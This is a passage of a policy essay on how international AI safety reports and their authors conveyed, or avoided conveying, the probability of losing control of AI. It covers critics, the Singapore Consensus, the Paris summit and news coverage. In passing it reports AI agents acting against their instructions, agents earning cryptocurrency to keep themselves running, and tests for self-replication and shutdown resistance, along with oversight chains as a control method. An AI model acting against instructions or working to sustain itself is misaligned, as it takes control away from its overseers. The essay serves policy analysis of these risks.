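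The paper on cyberattacks appeared in December 2025, slightly too late for the 2026 report, which covers evidence published before that month. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general method, appeared the same month. John McDermid, a senior adviser to the 2026 report, was among its expert advisers and reviewers. So at least one adviser to the report knew that researchers were working on such estimates, at least for risks with a factual record.

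### The UN panel's preliminary report

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has likewise put its main message in words rather than numbers. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its central warning, given in the panel's introduction, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This compares two speeds and doesn't indicate how large the risk was to begin with. Neither the introduction nor the co-chairs' statements in the press release give a probability of catastrophe.

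In the same introduction, the panel describes an "evidence challenge", which keeps only the evidence dilemma's warning against waiting too long. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further, saying that "the cost of waiting is rising". In the earlier calculation, these are claims about q, the chance of a usable warning, not the probability of danger.

Xinhua also quotes Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, as saying that the risks are "too high". This implies an acceptable level of risk, but she gave no figure for that level or for the risks themselves. The panel could be more specific in later publications. It plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues and another annual report before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

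### Bengio at the Security Council

In February 2026, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that current systems posed no "immediate" risk of loss of control. He sounded much more alarmed on 23 September, when he addressed the UN Security Council in his own name. By then, AI agents from leading companies had acted against their instructions in a number of incidents that year. Bengio told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that independent experts had validated the reports of the agents' behaviour.

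The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because they came more than seven months apart and in the speech he also counted misuse by terrorists and the concentration of power among the threats. But a diplomat who heard the speech would have come away with a very different sense of urgency from one who had read the report.

He was also free to recommend policies, which the report avoids. He called for governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, report all security incidents, and show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. He rejected the companies' argument that they are trapped in a race, because he believed they chose to race and could slow down.

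On likelihood, though, the speech is close to the report. Bengio said that the future "remains uncertain and debated" but that the severity of the risks is "extraordinary". The 2026 report similarly describes loss of control as having uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Bengio had publicly given a figure of about 20 percent in 2023, and at the Security Council he had no co-authors to persuade and no rule of neutrality to follow, but he still gave no probability. He may have thought a number would distract from a short speech, or he may have lost confidence in his earlier figure. In either case, the report's drafting rules can't be the only reason he avoids giving a probability.

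Bengio compared humanity's situation to a car speeding into dense fog, with his children and grandson on board. A driver in fog doesn't need to know the probability of an obstacle to decide to slow down, because doing so adds only a few minutes to the trip. But some of his proposals would be more burdensome than a short delay, and compulsory insurance would require insurers to estimate a probability. An insurer that covers £10 billion of damage has to charge at least £10 million a year if it thinks the annual chance of paying out in full is one in a thousand, and at least £1 billion if it thinks the chance is one in ten. If insurers couldn't tell which estimate was closer, many would refuse to sell the cover, and without it the developer could not legally release its system.

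## How critics on both sides judged the report

Few people seem to have publicly criticised the International AI Safety Report for giving no probability of catastrophe. The most direct criticism of its treatment of likelihood is a few paragraphs in a June 2024 newsletter, whose author had looked only briefly at the interim report. Most other critics objected to the report's emphasis or to how governments received it.

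Criticism may be more common than this suggests, since online forums could well contain more. Brief searches found no reaction to any edition from ControlAI or PauseAI, which campaign for limits on advanced AI, or from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes new technology regulation.

### The complaint about "experts disagree"

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter (*AI #70*) that the interim report disappointed him. He estimated that more than 95 percent of it dealt with standard concerns such as job losses, deepfakes and privacy. He paraphrased its one section on loss of control as saying that experts disagree, "so who can say". He also complained that the report called loss of control "not necessarily catastrophic" and mentioned extinction only once. He found it "in effect highly dismissive" of existential dangers, and thought it implicitly treated uncertainty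 as a reason to focus on issues like bias.

Some of this criticism is unfair. When Bengio and the writing group called loss of control "not necessarily catastrophic", they were separating loss of control from catastrophe, as any estimate of the risk would also have to do. Counting words doesn't show much about their position, because they conclude in the same chapter that the severity could be extreme. The 95 percent figure also seems to include the material on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could themselves cause a catastrophe.

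Mowshowitz had a better point about likelihood, although he didn't ask for a number. A minister who reads that experts disagree may think that their views cancel out and that nothing follows. But some of the experts in the interim report considered loss of control likely, which ordinarily means a probability above 50 percent. If the minister thinks there is a one-in-five chance that those experts are right, her own probability has to be above

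0.2 × 50% = 10%

whatever the other experts believe. To get below 1 percent, she would have to be more than 98 percent sure that they are wrong. The disagreement is therefore a reason for concern in itself, and the interim report leaves readers to work this out.

The 2026 report partly met Mowshowitz's complaint about emphasis by dropping bias, privacy and several other subjects. But it moved further from what he wanted on likelihood. It no longer mentions a group of experts who consider loss of control likely, so readers can't do the calculation above. There is no sign that his criticism influenced either change.

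He may also have overestimated how much a dismissive report would matter. In the same issue, he covers the AI Seoul Summit, held the month the interim report came out. He cites a summary describing the ministers' joint statement as "super explicit about existential risk". He also reproduces commitments in which more than a dozen AI companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below them. So governments and companies made fairly strong statements even though the report was vague about likelihood. This is only weak evidence, because officials had probably negotiated most of those texts before the report was finished.

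None of the report's contributors seems to have answered Mowshowitz directly. The most relevant defence comes from Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2025 report and opposes using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* quotes him as saying that "laying out where experts disagree is quite helpful", because it shows where more work is needed. This is a good reason to explain what the experts disagree about, as the editions do, but also to give the number of experts on each side, since that number can affect what work is needed. If 99 experts in 100 agree, the next step might be to find out what the last one knows, whereas an even split probably means that researchers need new evidence.

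Bengio gave another defence when he presented the 2025 report. According to Carrier Management (2025), he said that researchers disagree about future scenarios and about when AI will surpass people at a range of tasks, and that "nobody has a crystal ball". But people use probabilities because they are uncertain about the future. Weather forecasters give a 30 percent chance of rain when they don't know whether it will rain, and they can check their forecasts the next day. A forecast of catastrophe is harder to check, which is a better reason for giving no probability than uncertainty about the future.

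On the day the 2026 report came out, a journalist came close to asking Bengio for a probability. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the AI policy publication Transformer, he was asked whether anyone would solve misalignment before AI transformed society. Speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, he answered, "I really don't know," and added that he wasn't confident enough to retire and leave the work to others. He also said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people couldn't be "in total denial" about them. He made the risk sound serious but didn't estimate its probability.

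### Objections to the report's standing and emphasis

A sceptic could make the opposite complaint, that the International AI Safety Report gives speculation official standing by listing it beside harms that have already happened. The best evidence for this is how the report groups its risks. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, shows loss of control under "malfunctions", together with reliability problems such as invented information, flawed code and misleading medical advice. AI systems make such mistakes every day, but nobody has yet lost control of one in the report's sense. Readers who see both under one heading might assume that the evidence for them is similar.

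Some readers treat the report as official. Ali calls the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report" in an article about Princeton's contributors to it. The UK government states on its page for that edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but many people who hear about the report will never see that page.

The best reply to sceptics is the 2026 report's warning that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean it is likely. But a sceptic who thinks the chance of losing control of AI is one in a million has as much reason as Mowshowitz to want the report to give a number, though they would probably not trust the people who chose it.

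Nobody seems to have published this complaint against the report in quite this form. Several people made related ones, but their objections were to its tone or emphasis, or to the wider attention to AI safety:

- Seoighe, the Irish nominee, objected in 2024 to a tone he found excessively negative, and didn't mention a probability.
- Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, welcomed a turn away from AI safety after the Paris summit of February 2025. His target in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* was the direction of the summits.
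- Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser, took part in a panel on the newly released 2026 report. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, she argued for attention to "systemic risk", including manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion.

Nelson's argument doesn't depend on how likely loss of control is. Someone who put the chance at 20 percent could still think governments were neglecting manipulation and jobs. The 2026 report covers both subjects, so her disagreement with it may be mostly about how much space and urgency to give them.

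Industry reactions are hard to find. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, from the British trade association techUK, gave an initial reading of what the interim report might mean for the AI industry and invited members to send in their views. It neither attacked nor defended the report.

### Disagreement as a reason for research

No outside critic seems to have asked the writers to publish a range of estimates or to define words such as "likely", though a critic could accept their caution and still ask for either. Researchers who wanted better ways to produce such estimates came closest.

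More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), quoted the 2025 report's sentence about the three groups of experts and concluded that this range of opinion showed a need for better methods of assessing the risk.

They also suggested methods, including probabilistic risk assessment and expert elicitation. They pointed out that the usual quantitative methods come from insurance, and that these work well for harms that are easy to express in money but can miss risks that arise when several problems interact. Better measurement, they argued, would reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, a regulator who knows only that a system's failure rate is between 1 and 20 percent has to prepare for 20. If tests narrow the range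 to between 1 and 3 percent, the regulator can allow more uses without taking a bigger risk.

Tegmark and colleagues also proposed estimating how likely each promising method of controlling AI is to work. Their example was research at MIT on "nested scalable oversight", in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. Suppose a person supervises a weak system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on through four steps. If each step works 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones worked, the whole chain works

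0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the time. The remaining 19 percent is not the probability of loss of control, because the most capable system would also have to try to escape control and be able to do it. But researchers can measure the success of each step in experiments. They would still have to show that the results apply to systems more capable than the ones they tested.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who helped to coordinate the document, emphasised the agreement in it. He told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". This doesn't contradict the passage about disagreement that the document quotes, because people can agree on what to study while disagreeing about how large the danger is. But a reader of the interview could easily mistake agreement on what to study for agreement that the danger is large.

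The Singapore document is also only partly independent of the report. Bengio was on its planning committee, and two of its writing coordinators, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, had worked on the International AI Safety Report. When they quoted the report's sentence about the three groups, they were partly quoting their own work. Other contributors came from organisations that are much more worried about AI, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Mathias Kirk Bonde of ControlAI. They contributed as individuals, and their names on the document don't show that they approved of the sentence.

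The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), followed a second meeting in May 2026. Its section on loss of control no longer quotes the three groups. The table compares that section in the two editions.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | No consensus on likelihood, with the three groups quoted | "Credible fears" about some AI systems, with no account of how far experts disagree |
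| Current systems | Not capable enough for loss of control | Not capable enough for loss of control |
| State of the science | Needs better methods, to obtain more evidence and consensus | "Much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science" |
| Suggested research | Estimate how likely each control method is to work | Test for abilities such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and prepare defences against autonomous agents online |

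The fear is that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Casper and Mindermann mention agents that had earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. This warning sounds more alarming than the 2025 edition, but the outcome could be milder than the catastrophes in the older debate. Invasive species are very hard to remove, but they usually damage the places they invade without destroying them. The comparison is similar to the interim report's example of computer viruses.

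Casper and Mindermann are also careful about the evidence, describing the experiments on self-replication and shutdown as early evidence about individual abilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. But they dropped the separate section on the science of measurement and the loss-of-control section's proposal to estimate how successful control methods are. They don't explain these changes. Perhaps tests of particular abilities seemed more urgent after a year in which AI agents had become much more autonomous. As a result, the 2026 document has better information about what AI systems can do but gives readers less help in judging how likely those systems are to escape control.

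### The Paris summit

The Paris AI Action Summit, which began less than two weeks after the 2025 report came out, should be a good test of whether vague wording lets governments delay. The organisers confined discussion of the report to a back room, according to both *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and that the summit played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI.

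No French official in these accounts cites the disagreement among experts. The report does not support the banners' complete dismissal of the danger, since it includes the view of some experts that loss of control is likely. A government that regarded the danger as science fiction would probably have dismissed an estimate of 5 percent too. France also had economic reasons to change the subject, because President Macron was using the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a probability estimate would have made governments act, or that the lack of one let them delay.

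Critics of the summit mostly blamed France. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that France had supported the report. He called the report "well done" and thought France was "dangerously wrong to dismiss it". Mowshowitz, who had strongly criticized the interim report, wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the meeting was mainly "coordination against AI Safety".

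Some of the report's defenders overstated the agreement behind it. RUSI described it as a summary of the scientific consensus on AI risks, although there was no consensus on the likelihood of loss of control. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) described it as "signed by more than 150 experts", but Bengio counts 96. The column also reported Tegmark's view that the summit should at least have addressed the report's security concerns.

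### News coverage

Coverage of the 2025 report often put the alarming part first and the disagreement later. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) led with loss of control and wrongly claimed in a picture caption that the report "pushed for tighter regulations". The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio was warning at the time about a race between AI companies, and readers could easily have mistaken his opinions for the report's findings.

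Other outlets reported the disagreement among experts. Information Age, an Australian magazine for computing professionals, opened *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report* with unemployment, terrorism and humanity "losing control of its own creation", then explained that the experts differed on how likely or how close the worst outcomes were. Computer Weekly mentioned fears of an extinction-level event and added that opinion on loss of control varied greatly. These articles gave roughly the same information about likelihood as the report's summary, but anyone who stopped after the first paragraph saw only the warning.

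Coverage of the 2026 report said less about the disagreement. Computer Weekly reported that AI systems couldn't yet cause loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to know when or how they might. The German technology publisher Heise led its article, *AI Safety Report 2026*, with the inadequacy of existing safety practices. Journalists may have followed the text, since the 2026 executive summary no longer mentions that experts disagree about loss of control. These articles are too few to show how the press as a whole treated either edition, but none of them treated the experts' disagreement as a reason to stop worrying.

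Probability estimates from other sources got a stronger reaction. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard warnings of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe as a safety alarm, and less as a "probabilistic thought experiment". It compared AI with planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was about to brief other senators.

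The figure was probably not the only cause. Axios also noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Still, the reaction supports the worry that a single percentage in an official report would have drawn attention away from the rest of it. But omitting the percentage didn't keep such figures out of politics, and a senator who wanted to know whether one in ten was a common or an extreme estimate among researchers could not have found out from the 2026 report.
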